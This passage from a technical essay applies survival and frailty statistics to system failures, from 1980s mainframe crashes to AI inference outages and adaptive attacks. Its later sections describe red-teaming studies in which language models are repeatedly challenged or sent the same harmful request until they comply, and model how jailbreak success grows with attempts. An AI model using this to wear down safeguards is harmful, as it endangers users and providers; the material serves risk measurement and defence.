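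The success curve is enough to predict how often an agent will succeed on similar tasks, but the reason the hazard changes matters when deciding how to use the agent. If long runs become more error-prone as they go on, stopping at an intermediate result, checking it and starting afresh can help. Starting afresh won't help by itself if the apparent change in hazard comes only from mixing easy and hard tasks.

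### What each kind of data identifies

The table lists what unlimited data of each kind would determine, assuming that the log records all failures and exposure.

| Data | What it identifies | What it leaves open or requires |
|---|---|---|
| One unit's failure rate over time | The product of baseline, frailty and pressure | How to divide the product |
| Several units over the same periods | Ratios between units and between periods, and whether the multiplicative form fits | The intrinsic level, and whether an unusual unit got worse or drew more attacks |
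| The same, with a known pressure in one period | Intrinsic rates at the reference level | Requires units that did not change and pressure that reached them equally |
| One failure time per unit | The failure rate of the surviving group | Selection and true time dependence look the same unless the analyst assumes particular curves |
| One failure time per unit, with a fixed observed difference | Frailty and time dependence | Requires a finite mean or a substitute condition, and frailty unrelated to the difference |
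| One failure time per unit, with a stress that changes at a known time | Frailty and time dependence, without a finite mean | Requires a change that does not respond to failures |
| Repeated failures of each unit | Frailty and time dependence, without a finite mean | Requires stable frailty and no effect of one failure on the next |
| One agent run per task, over many task lengths | The success curve and a lower limit on k | Whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises |
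| Several agent runs per task | How much success varies between tasks of the same length, and k within the frailty model | Whether k describes progress through a task or the greater difficulty of longer tasks |
| Checkpoints within agent runs | Whether the hazard rises in some tasks of that length | Whether the same is true at other lengths |
| Checkpoints in the same task at two lengths | Whether the same steps become harder in a longer task | Requires versions that differ only in length |

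## Server load as a cause of failures

Load is the easiest kind of pressure to measure because a provider's servers already track incoming requests and free memory. It can therefore go into the failure equation as a measured stress x(t) rather than as part of the hidden factor s(t). The effect of load is harder to estimate, partly because failures change the load.

### Crashes on shared mainframes

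Computer scientists began to relate failures to workload around 1980, on mainframes that many people used at once. Castillo and Siewiorek modeled failures as a Poisson process with a random rate whose average follows the daily rise and fall in use. They reasoned that a fault is more likely to crash the machine while it is running the operating system's own code, and that the time spent running that code varies with use. *Permanent CPU Errors and System Activity* (Iyer and Rossetti, 1983) describes their model as one of the few attempts to explain the pattern.

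Rossetti and Iyer (1982), in *Software Related Failures on the IBM 3081*, studied a machine at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center with about 150 users on a typical day. They examined all 177 abnormal shutdowns from March 1981 to April 1982, 108 of which involved software. Staff investigated each shutdown and recorded its cause. Rossetti and Iyer matched each shutdown with the average load over the hour before it.

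The risk of a software crash rose with the operating system's overhead and with the number of input and output operations. On a logarithmic scale, risk had a correlation of 0.95 with overhead and 0.91 with input and output operations. Total processor use showed no such relationship, but the processors were close to full most of the time, so there was too little variation to detect one easily.

Some of the failures suggest why interactive load matters. A monitoring component failed when more than 250 people logged on, because its table had only 250 entries, though the system did not crash. A full crash happened after a user paused between typing a name and a password. Other users changed the password directory during the pause, which left the login program with outdated pointers. Both defects had been there all along, and heavier or more varied use triggered them. Load had changed the operational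 profile, the mix of things the software had to do. A smooth multiplier such as exp(β·x) describes the table failure poorly, because that failure occurs only when load passes a fixed threshold.

The machine also became more reliable during the study. The mean time between software failures rose from 68 hours in the first few months to 110 hours between September 1981 and April 1982, although load reached its peak more often in the later period. Pooling the two periods may underestimate the effect of load, because the busiest months came after many of the repairs.

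The times between failures also fitted a Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.647, which normally means a falling hazard. Repairs could explain this, but a failure rate that rises and falls with load can produce the same curve even without repairs, because short gaps come mostly from busy periods and long gaps from quiet ones. A mixture of weak and strong units makes a group's hazard appear to fall in the same way. Iyer and Rossetti (1985) concluded that software reliability measurements are not representative unless they account for workload.

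Hardware errors also increased with load. The 1983 study covers 507 processor-related errors on two IBM mainframes over three years, and classifies 85 as permanent. A single failed memory cell could produce a long burst of error records, so Iyer and Rossetti merged errors of the same type that occurred within five minutes of each other. The permanent errors averaged 22 records each. Without the merging, a few broken cells during a busy period could have created most of the apparent relationship with load.

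High load may also reveal faults that already exist. A broken memory cell does no harm until a program reads it, and programs read more memory when there is more work. Iyer and Rossetti argued that the delay between a fault and its discovery hardly affected their results, since even at the lowest paging rate most of the memory would be used within about 20 minutes, while load took about an hour to change much. Chillarege (1986), in *Fault and Error Latency Under Real Workload*, found that the delay depends strongly on workload. If load only reveals faults, reducing load postpones failures without preventing the underlying damage.

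### Measuring the risk at a given load

The number of failures at each load level is misleading, because a system spends more time at some levels than at others. Few cars travel at 150 miles an hour, so few crash at that speed, however dangerous it is. Let ℓ(x) be the share of time that the system spends at load x, and f(x) the probability that a failure occurs and the load is x. Rossetti and Iyer divide one by the other to get the probability of failure at a given load:

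g(x) = f(x) / ℓ(x)

They then define a load hazard by analogy with the hazard over time,

z(x) = g(x) / (1 − G(x))

where G(x) is g added up over all loads below x, as a share of its total. They call z(x) the fundamental hazard because it is meant to be a property of the system, whatever its pattern of use. Multiplying it by ℓ(x) gives the apparent hazard, which applies to one pattern of use. The apparent hazard can fall at high loads simply because the system rarely reaches them.

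The denominator in z(x) can make z(x) rise with load even when load has no effect on failure. Suppose load runs from 0 to 100 and the probability of failure is the same at every level. Then G(x) is x/100 and z(x) is proportional to 1/(100 − x), so z(x) is 5 times as high at a load of 90 as at 50, and 50 times as high at 99. The denominator makes sense in an ordinary hazard because a unit has to survive nine weeks to reach its tenth. But a server can reach a load of 90 many times a day, whether or not it failed at lower loads the day before.

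In the 1983 study, Iyer and Rossetti assume that load rises steadily until an error occurs, and replace 1 − G(x) with the share of time at load x or above. Like 1 − G(x), this share shrinks towards zero at the highest loads. They call their assumption conservative because it ignores the extra stress of fluctuating load, but the shrinking denominator raises the estimate. From the plots of g(x), they first judged that total processor use did not cause permanent errors, but the hazard plots then showed a moderately strong relationship between the two.

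g(x) is safer to rely on. It was also higher at high loads for paging and for input and output operations, so the mainframe studies support an effect of load, but they give much weaker support for its steepness. Iyer and Rossetti (1986), in *A Measurement-Based Model for Workload Dependence of CPU Errors*, warned that running a system near its limits may lose more in reliability than it gains in performance. That advice depends on how steep the curve is near those limits.

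All these studies are observational. Rossetti and Iyer treated causes unrelated to load as noise, but on a working day load rises together with the number of inexperienced users, the variety of jobs and perhaps the number of changes staff make to the system.

Iyer and Rossetti also suggested splitting the error rate into a constant inherent rate and a rate induced by use, which depends on the level of load and how fast it changes. They add the two rates, whereas the equation with frailty and pressure multiplies its terms. Adding is more realistic for an AI service that refuses requests when its servers are full, because a full server refuses them regardless of how good the model is. Suppose two versions fail on 1 and 2 of every 100,000 requests, and overload adds 3 failures per 100,000 to each. Their rates rise to 4 and 5, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.25. An operator who fits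 a multiplicative model to all failures together would wrongly conclude that the worse version had become more robust under load.

It therefore helps to model cases where the user gets no answer, because of an error, timeout or outage, separately from cases where the answer is worse than it would have been under light load.

### When there is no answer

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies all 156 high-severity incidents in a Microsoft language-model service between April and June 2025. Of these, 94 (60 per cent) were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model on each request. Infrastructure accounted for 20 per cent, model configuration for 16 per cent and operational mistakes for 4 per cent.

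Timeouts made up about 40 per cent of the engine failures, and exhausted resources such as memory about 29 per cent. Together these are roughly 65 incidents, or 42 per cent of all incidents. This share is only a rough guide to how often load was involved, because a timeout can come from one very long request on a lightly loaded server, and some of the infrastructure incidents came from a shortage of computing capacity. When an incident had several causes, the engineers recorded the one that came first in its summary. Nearly half of all incidents needed no action beyond monitoring, which is consistent with temporary overload but also with many other passing faults.

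Some failures depend on the service's own settings as much as on load. In one case, the front end timed out on long requests, although the servers behind it eventually finished them. The engineers introduced streaming, which keeps the connection active by sending the answer in pieces. One customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72 per cent of requests in February 2025 to 0.47 per cent in March. Ranganathan and colleagues describe this as an association, but it shows how far the apparent effect of load could shift after an update that does not change the model.

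An earlier study of Microsoft's services covers June 2020 to February 2024. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that the main symptom of high-severity incidents was slow or failing service in 49.8 per cent of cases, failed deployments in 35.7 per cent and invalid output in 14.5 per cent. Load appears in several of their five categories of root cause, though it has no category of its own. For example, they class it as a configuration problem when a surge of users runs into a fixed limit. Engineers resolved 6.3 per cent of the incidents by adding machines and 5.4 per cent by raising a limit, which also suggests that load played a part.

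Neither study can show how much load raises the failure rate. Both describe the conditions when something went wrong, which corresponds to f(x), but not how often the service was equally busy and worked normally, which is ℓ(x). Chen and colleagues report that incidents rose almost tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, but use also rose enormously in the same period, so the failure rate per request may have gone up or down.

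*BurstGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a record of 10.31 million requests, including successful ones, collected over 213 days from a regional provider that used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. More than 5 per cent of requests to ChatGPT's conversation service failed. That failure rate is now mainly of historical interest, but the timing of requests still matters. Conversation requests were more common during working hours and on weekdays. Requests from other programs came in irregular bursts at any time, probably because many of them were automated.

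Wang and colleagues model the gaps between requests with a gamma distribution. The standard deviation of the gaps is 1/√α times their mean, where α is the distribution's shape parameter, so traffic is burstier when α is smaller. Arrivals are Poisson when α is 1. Suppose a service receives 100 requests a minute on average and can handle 120. With Poisson arrivals, the count per minute has a standard deviation of about 10, and demand exceeds capacity in about 2 per cent of minutes. If α is 0.25 and the average load is unchanged, the standard deviation is about 20, and demand exceeds capacity in about 16 per cent of minutes.

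Wang and colleagues trace most of the failures to memory. While a model writes an answer, the server keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a store called the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so a burst of requests can fill the memory within moments. The hourly averages that Rossetti and Iyer used for the mainframe would hide such a burst.

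### When the answer is worse

Heavy server load can unintentionally change an AI system's answer. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and batches tend to be larger when more requests are waiting. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but if two possible next words are almost tied, it can change which one the system picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

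In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to an open model, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. With software whose results did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The experiment shows that answers can change with batch size, but it does not show that they get worse. There is no obvious reason for rounding to favour wrong answers, so it probably has more effect on which requests fail than on how many.

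Rerouting could have a larger effect. When one group of servers is full, a provider may send requests to another group with different hardware or settings, or even a different model. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes a routing fault that sent some Claude requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change to load balancing the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong servers, so some users had one bad answer after another. In a frailty model, those accounts would wrongly appear inherently weak, and in a latent-state model the worst hours would wrongly appear to be a wave of pressure.

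Anthropic also stated that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributed the complaints to infrastructure bugs. That rules out a deliberate policy at one company, but not accidental effects, which can arise from changes such as the one to load balancing.

A provider could also save capacity by limiting how long a model reasons before it answers, which would probably hurt most on difficult questions. Ranganathan and colleagues report a milder measure, taken after bursts of traffic with unusually high sampling parameters (the settings that control how a model generates output) overwhelmed some vision and reasoning models. Engineers limited those parameters and slowed down individual clients. Service became more stable, but the study does not report whether the answers changed.

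In the most direct case from the same study, the service occasionally produced malformed speech output under load, which other programs could not read. The evidence that load makes ordinary text answers less accurate is much weaker than the evidence that it causes timeouts.

Bad answers are also easier to miss than timeouts, which leave an error code. A wrong answer counts as a success until someone checks it. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent for other cloud services, and that users often noticed the invalid output. If users check less carefully when they are busy, the recorded rate of bad answers could fall at peak times.

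If an AI agent's search tool times out, the agent may answer from memory instead, so a missing answer from the tool can lead to a wrong answer from the agent.

### How failures add to the load

Programs usually retry a failed request automatically, and people press the button again. If a share p of attempts fails and users retry every failure until it succeeds, each original request leads on average to

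1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

attempts. A failure rate of 5 per cent adds about 5 per cent to the load, 20 per cent adds a quarter, and 50 per cent doubles it.

The formula treats p as fixed, but p may itself rise with load. Suppose 80 new requests arrive every second. The service fails on 1 per cent of attempts when there are at most 100 a second, and on half of all attempts when there are more. Normally there are about 81 attempts a second. If a brief burst pushes attempts above 100, half of them fail and come back as retries on top of the new requests. Attempts climb to 160 a second and stay there after the burst ends, because 80 succeed each second while 80 new requests arrive. The overload ends only if new requests fall below 50 a second or someone limits the retries.

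A latent-state model fitted to these failures would have a calm state and a pressed state, and might predict failures quite well. But calling the pressed state outside stress would be wrong, because the service's own failures keep it going. This feedback also violates the Markov-modulated Poisson process's assumption that the hidden state changes independently of how many failures occur.

Retries also bias estimates of frailty. Suppose two versions each receive 1,000 original requests on separate servers, and version A fails on 5 per cent of attempts and version B on 20 per cent, whatever the load. If every failed request is retried until it succeeds, A receives about 1,053 attempts and B receives 1,250. If an analyst treats attempts as external load, B appears to have 19 per cent more load than A, and the model may attribute some of B's higher failure rate to that load and underestimate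 B's frailty. If both versions share servers, B's retries also slow down A, which makes the two versions look more alike than they are.

The ratio between the versions also depends on how failures are counted. B has 4 times as many failures per attempt and 4.75 times as many per original request. If users give up after three failed attempts and the attempts are independent, B leaves 64 times as many requests unanswered. In a real overload the attempts are not independent, because a retry a second later reaches the same overloaded servers. Both versions therefore leave more requests unanswered than this calculation suggests.

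Retries can also help. Chen and colleagues found that 19.7 per cent of high-severity incidents resolved themselves, in some cases through retries with back-off (waiting before each new attempt). Failures sometimes reduce load, because a crashed server stops accepting work, some users leave, and engineers restrict traffic. For this reason, Iyer and Rossetti used the five-minute interval before the one that contained an error. An AI provider can likewise use the load just before a request arrives, which excludes the immediate effects of the failure but not retries from earlier failures.

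### Which measures of load to use

A model that only predicts failures in the next few minutes can use total attempts, including retries, because the servers have to process all of them. To separate a version's own weakness from load, the provider needs a measure of load that the version's failures have not changed. The number of first attempts comes closest, though it can fall if users leave an unreliable version. Ranganathan and colleagues mention several other quantities engineers can monitor.

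| Measure | What it captures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts per second | Demand before retries | Each retry needs a link to its original request |
| Tokens waiting for processing | Work in the queue, where one long request can outweigh many short ones | Retries add to it |
| Share of KV cache in use | How close a server is to running out of memory | Slow requests occupy memory for longer |
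| Batch size | A possible cause of numerical differences | It can change while the model is writing an answer |
| Server type and configuration | Whether rerouting changed the conditions | A new configuration may amount to a new unit |
| Time to the first token | The delay that users experience | It is partly a symptom of failure |

Response delay is easy to record and therefore tempting to use as a measure of load, but server faults can increase it as well as demand. Between April and June 2025, the number of tokens that Microsoft's service generated rose by 27 per cent, and the 75th percentile of the time to the first token rose from 0.21 to 0.27 seconds. A model that treats this delay as load will attribute some of the server's fault to demand.

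The model also has to include the type of request. Daytime conversations and overnight automated jobs differ in difficulty as well as number, so comparing busy and quiet hours mixes the effect of load with the effect of request type, unless the provider varies the load at random. Load from other customers on the same servers helps separate the two effects, because it can rise while one customer's own requests stay the same. It helps less when a few accounts generate much of the traffic, because their retries then make up a large part of everyone else's load.

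## Attackers who adapt to the system

Failed requests add to server load through retries, and successful attacks can likewise attract more attacks. Most failure models, including the Markov-modulated Poisson process, let attacks and load affect failures but not the reverse. That may be reasonable for a campaign that hits every provider at once, but it poorly describes attackers who try several deployments and return only to the ones where they succeeded.

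### External and internal pressure

Kalbfleisch and Prentice, in their textbook on failure-time data, divide variables that change over time into external and internal ones. *Review for Dynamic Prediction in Clinical Survival Analysis* (2023) defines an external variable as one whose values are not affected by the unit's failure. An internal variable is typically a measurement on the unit itself, such as a patient's blood pressure, and usually exists only while the unit survives. *The R package ebmstate for disease progression analysis* (2022) formally defines a variable as external if, given its present value, its future path adds no information about the present hazard.

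Attack volume fails this condition when attackers react to success. Suppose a deployment has a 10 per cent chance of a breach in any week, and attacks are heavy the next week with probability 0.8 after a breach and 0.2 otherwise. If we learn that attacks were heavy in one week, the probability that a breach occurred the week before rises from 10 to 31 per cent (0.08/0.26). The later attacks can't have caused the earlier breach, so breaches must influence later attacks.

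An analyst can still estimate how the hazard depends on attacks up to the present. But they can no longer validly choose a future path of attack pressure and calculate the chance of surviving it, because the path already contains information about failures. If attackers always stay away until the first breach, heavy attacks from week 5 mean that a breach has already happened, yet the Poisson formula would still give some probability of no failures along that path. A forecast therefore has to model the attackers' reaction too. In a medical example, the ebmstate paper replaces the states "alive" and "deceased" with "alive without transplant", "alive with transplant" and "deceased". An AI operator could similarly use "not targeted", "targeted" and "breached", and estimate the rate of each move between them.

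Internal variables also make comparisons harder to interpret. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts Kalbfleisch and Prentice's 1980 warning that leaving out such a variable can bias the analysis, but including it may hide part of the effect of interest. Suppose a new model version is twice as vulnerable as the old one and attackers respond by doubling their effort, so it has four times as many breaches. A hazard model that includes attack effort gives a ratio of 2, which is the difference in vulnerability, while one that omits it gives 4, which is the increase in breaches the operator will see for as long as attackers behave this way.

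The problem is worse if the operator also reacts, for instance by switching on a stricter filter wherever attacks are heavy. If the model leaves out attack volume, the filter looks harmful because it runs mainly on deployments under attack, but including attack volume hides any benefit that comes from attackers losing interest. Kalbfleisch and Prentice had no convincing remedy, and Robins supplied one in 1986. His approach estimates the filter's effect in a population where its setting is no longer associated with earlier attack volume. One way to do this is to weight each deployment-week by the inverse of the probability, given its history, of the filter setting it had. The log must then contain whatever the operator based the decision on, and deployments with similar histories must sometimes have had different settings.

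### How attackers exaggerate differences between units

Suppose that attackers can tell which deployments are weak, and that the effort they spend on a deployment is proportional to its frailty to the power g. With other conditions equal, the breach rate of unit i is then proportional to

Zᵢ × Zᵢ^g = Zᵢ^(1 + g)

and the observed ratio between two units is the true ratio to the power 1 + g.

| g | How attackers spread their effort | Observed ratio when the true ratio is 2 |
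|---|---|---|
| −1 | Half as much on a unit that is twice as weak | 1 |
| 0 | Without regard to weakness | 2 |
| 0.5 | Somewhat more on weak units | 2.8 |
| 1 | In proportion to weakness | 4 |
| 2 | Mostly on the weakest units | 8 |

A longer log does not help separate Z from g, because they affect the breach rate only through Z^(1 + g). The ratio of 2 between the two versions in the earlier example could come from a true ratio of 1.4 with g = 1. Estimates of how much a fleet varies are distorted even more. If frailty is lognormal with a variance of 0.5, and g is 1, the apparent frailty variance is about 4.1.

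Negative values of g are plausible where the best-defended deployments hold the most valuable data. At g = −1, the extra attacks exactly cancel the effect of the better defences, and a frailty model would show no difference between the units.

Attackers can also react to hardening by shifting their effort to weaker deployments. Suppose two deployments each have a frailty of 2, receive 100 hours of attack effort a month and have 10 breaches a month. The operator hardens one of them, which halves its frailty, and attackers then divide the same 200 hours in proportion to frailty. The hardened deployment gets 67 hours and 3.3 breaches, and the other gets 133 hours and 13.3 breaches. The hardened deployment would have had 5 breaches if attackers had not moved, so its breach count overstates the benefit of hardening, while the unchanged deployment seems to have become worse. Total breaches fall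 from 20 to 16.7, which is a smaller drop than the fall to 15 that the operator might have expected.

This credit is also temporary. If the operator later hardens the second deployment by the same amount, attackers again split evenly between the two, and breaches at the first rise from 3.3 to 5 even though nothing about it has changed. If attackers abandon the first deployment, it will have no breaches whether its frailty is 1 or 0.1.

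### Effort in place of time

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring a system's resistance per unit of attackers' effort instead of per unit of time, because time without attacks gives no evidence about its defences. They compare this to a nuclear reactor's protection system, which engineers judge by its probability of failure per demand. It would be unreasonable to rate that system lower because it was needed more often.

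If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the analogue of the survival curve is R(e) = P(E > e), and the hazard per unit of effort is

h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

where f is the probability density of E. The number of breaches over a month then depends on two processes: how breaches depend on effort, and how effort arrives over time. Littlewood and colleagues concentrate on the first, which they regard as closer to a property of the system. In the equation with frailty and pressure, this amounts to using attack effort as the exposure. The bias from g disappears if effort is measured correctly, because dividing Z^(1 + g) by Z^g leaves Z.

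Effort is hard to measure. In their account, it includes money, elapsed time, and the attacker's skill and experience. It also includes what an attacker learns offline or by practising on a different system, which doesn't appear in the target's log. An AI provider can count suspicious requests, but the work behind a single request may have taken a minute or a month.

Suppose the provider does have a good measure. Whether an ordinary frailty model then works depends on how attackers choose their targets. For a unit with frailty Z, the probability of the whole record is a product over days of two terms:

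P(failures today | history, effort today, Z) × P(effort today | history, Z)

If attackers know only what the log contains, such as past breaches, then Z drops out of the second term, so that term is the same for every possible frailty and does not affect the estimate. *Linear mixed models with endogenous covariates* (2019) discusses a similar condition in a study of how much people walk. A person's recent step count reflects lasting personal differences, but the paper argues that earlier recorded step counts should largely account for those differences.

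For example, suppose the frailty variance is 1 and a deployment has 4 breaches in a month, when the average deployment would have 2 under average attack effort. The formula for one unit's frailty gives (1 + 4)/(1 + 2) = 1.67. But if an unlucky early breach led attackers to put twice the average effort into this deployment, the expected number is 4 and the estimate is (1 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 1, so the extra attacks account for all of its excess breaches.

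If attackers found a deployment's weakness through private tests, heavy attack on it is itself a sign of high frailty. A standard model doesn't use this information, so it pulls the estimates for heavily attacked deployments too far towards the average. The error shrinks as their records grow longer.

### Learning, giving up and patching

A constant hazard per unit of effort would make effort as convenient to use as time is in ordinary reliability work. Littlewood and colleagues see reasons why the hazard might fall or rise. Attackers probably start with the ideas they consider most promising, so each further hour is less likely to succeed. But they also learn from failure. Someone who guesses at random among 1,000 possible passwords, without repeating any, has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first try and a 1 in 100 chance after 900 failures. The two tendencies may roughly cancel. An owner who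 sees a long succession of small, separate attacks may also be justified in assuming a constant hazard, even if the hazard isn't constant for any single attacker. A constant hazard does exclude the possibility that some systems would resist unlimited effort, so that R(e) levels off above zero.

They also conclude that security never has the fixed operational profile that ordinary reliability work assumes. Attackers invent methods that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start, and they drop methods that seem exhausted. Attackers also copy one another, so breaches at different deployments are statistically dependent.

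Suppose that over a month the operator's patches cut the breaches from a given mix of attacks by 20 per cent, while attackers become 25 per cent more effective per hour. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the breach rate per hour does not change, and the log looks stationary even though the frailty and the pressure have both changed. If last month's attacks came back, last month's frailty estimate would be too high.

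Patching also makes it harder to estimate frailty from repeated failures, but leaving the defect in place does not solve this. When nobody repairs an ordinary program, its failures form a simple, stationary series. Littlewood and colleagues point out that an unrepaired security hole, however, may let many breaches follow the first with almost no effort, so breaches arrive in clusters. They define their effort variable only for the first breach through each vulnerability. An operator could do the same by grouping breaches by underlying cause and counting each group once, though this would leave far fewer events to analyze.

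### Intrusion experiments with students

Littlewood and colleagues suggested experiments with "tame" attackers, and some of them helped to run one. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot in which about 10 to 15 final-year computer engineering students were to attack a working university system of 22 workstations and a shared file server. The students had ordinary user accounts and reported on their own activity while an experimenter monitored them. The researchers planted no weaknesses. They chose students of similar expertise because they did not know how to combine skill and time into a single measure of effort. The pilot was mainly meant to test whether such data could be collected.

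From this and similar experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson hypothesized in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) that an attack goes through three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are unlikely, and any that occur are due more to luck, according to a companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997). Breaches are considerably more likely in the standard attack phase. Once the standard methods run out, the innovative phase begins and breaches become rare again. They found that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, as they would under a constant hazard, and concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply.

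This gives some support for using effort as a measure of exposure, but only in the middle phase. Over an attacker's whole career, the hypothesis implies a hazard that rises, levels off and then falls. If an operator's log mixes beginners with people who have used up the standard methods, the breach rate could change simply because the mix of attackers changed. The students were also assigned a target, so the experiment can measure how breaches depend on effort but not how attackers move between weak and strong systems. It therefore provides no estimate of g.

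### Language models under repeated challenge

Survival studies of language models also use pressure that researchers control. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) analysed 36,951 conversation turns from nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each conversation began with one of 700 questions in 39 subjects. If the model answered correctly, they challenged the answer in up to eight follow-up messages. They counted the first wrong answer as a failure, so the study measures when models abandon correct answers, not when they produce harmful outputs. They censored conversations that had no wrong answer after eight follow-ups.

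All nine models received the same eight message templates, so the attackers' strategy did not adapt to the model. Li and colleagues measured how much each message differed in meaning from the previous one, which they call prompt-to-prompt drift, and summed these differences to get cumulative drift. They then fitted a Cox model, which multiplies an unspecified baseline hazard by exp(β·x), and accelerated failure time models, in which the variables stretch or shrink the time to failure.

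Abrupt drift greatly increased the risk of failure. For GPT-4o, a one-unit increase multiplied the hazard by about 4.7 in the Cox model and cut the expected time to failure to about 15% of its length in the other type of model. Cumulative drift appeared protective, multiplying the time to failure by 1.4 to 2.6 depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to conversations whose subject shifts gradually.

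Differences in difficulty could produce the same protective effect. The analysis adjusts for four broad levels of difficulty, from elementary to professional, but has no frailty term for differences within a level. Suppose half the questions are shaky, with a failure probability of 0.2 after a mild message and 0.8 after an abrupt one, and half are firm, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2. Shaky questions make up 46 per cent of the conversations that survive one mild message, but 20 per cent of those that survive one abrupt message. If the next message is mild in both groups, 12 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second fail, so past drift looks protective even though no model has adapted.

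Cumulative drift is also an internal variable, because it stops growing when the conversation fails. The accelerated failure time models use summaries of whole conversations. If those summaries run only up to the failure, long conversations have more cumulative drift simply because they lasted longer. But the paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations.

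The finding about abrupt drift is more convincing. But because the templates are fixed, drift depends largely on which message follows which, so part of the effect may come from particular messages rather than the change in meaning. The size of the effect also varied over the conversation (p = 0.032), which violates the Cox model's assumption of a constant hazard ratio. Omitted frailty is one possible reason, since selection makes hazard ratios shrink toward 1 over time.

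Comparisons between the nine models have a different problem, because each model's record includes only the questions it first answered correctly. A weaker model's record omits more of the hard questions, which may make the model seem steadier than it is. Since all nine models received the same questions, a frailty term shared by all conversations about the same question could correct for some of this.

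These problems matter less for prediction. Li and colleagues used one fitted model as a warning system and tested it on 140 held-out conversations. It raised an alert before the failure in 76 per cent of the 88 conversations that failed, and gave false alerts in 19 per cent of the 52 that did not. With a simple threshold on drift, the detection rate was 62 per cent and the false alert rate was 32 per cent.

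Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, used an even simpler attack, repeating a harmful request word for word until the model complied or had resisted ten times. Three small open models each received 60 such requests. Phi-3 Mini complied with 52 per cent of them, Llama 3.2 with 10 per cent and Qwen 3 with 7 per cent. For Phi-3 Mini, the survival figures imply a hazard of about 11 per cent per attempt over the first five attempts and about 3 per cent over the next five.

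Topol interprets the early attempts as a period when the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during that period. But the protocol starts a fresh conversation, and the model's weights do not change between attempts. If every attempt starts afresh, the model is equally likely to comply with a given request each time, so the hazard can only fall because the model is more likely to comply with some requests than others. Topol does not model these differences between requests.

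Repeated attempts also increase the effect of scoring errors. Another language model judged the responses, and in a separate check it disagreed with human labels in 17 per cent of cases. If a judge wrongly marks just 1 per cent of refusals as compliance, nearly 10 per cent of the requests that the model always refuses will show a false success within ten attempts, which is as high as the whole rate for Llama 3.2.

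### A power law over repeated attempts

Differences between requests also determine what happens over hundreds or thousands of attempts. Let θ be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. If attempts are independent, the request survives N of them with probability (1 − θ)^N, which shrinks exponentially. Now let θ vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to θ^(α − 1) (1 − θ)^(β − 1). (This β is a shape parameter, not the effect of a measured stress.) Averaging over the requests gives the share that survives:

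S(N) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The approximation holds for large N and is a power law: multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor always divides the surviving share by the same amount. The exact formula also gives the hazard at the next attempt after N failures,

α / (α + β + N)

which falls steadily although the risk of each request never changes. Gamma frailty behaves in the same way, since (1 + vH)^(−1/v) approaches a power law with exponent 1/v.

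The table compares two groups of requests, both with an average risk of 10 per cent per attempt. The risk is the same for every request in the first group, but varies between requests in the second, following a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5.

| Attempts per request | Share surviving, identical requests | Share surviving, varied requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
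| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.065 |

Littlewood and colleagues asked whether many small attacks are equivalent to one large attack with the same total effort. The two are not equivalent in this example, where a thousand attempts on one randomly chosen request have a 93 per cent chance of at least one success, while one attempt on each of a thousand requests gives 100 successes on average.

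*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used a beta distribution to explain how often models solve coding and mathematics problems given many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proved that a power law in the number of attempts appears if and only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates itself follows a power law near zero, so the beta distribution is not essential. The long-run risk therefore depends on the requests that almost never succeed, which a short test reveals least about.

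Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested how well the formula extrapolates. They applied three automated attack methods to 159 harmful requests, with two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they estimated α by maximum likelihood and predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The prediction starts from the share S(n) that survived the n attempts of the test:

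S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^α

Its average error was 1.66 percentage points. The alternative, using each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points, largely because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

The beta distribution assumes the opposite, that every request eventually succeeds. If a model would always refuse some requests, the true curve levels off, and a test of 100 attempts cannot distinguish a risk of zero from one in 100,000. The good results at 1,000 attempts therefore do not guarantee good predictions at a million.

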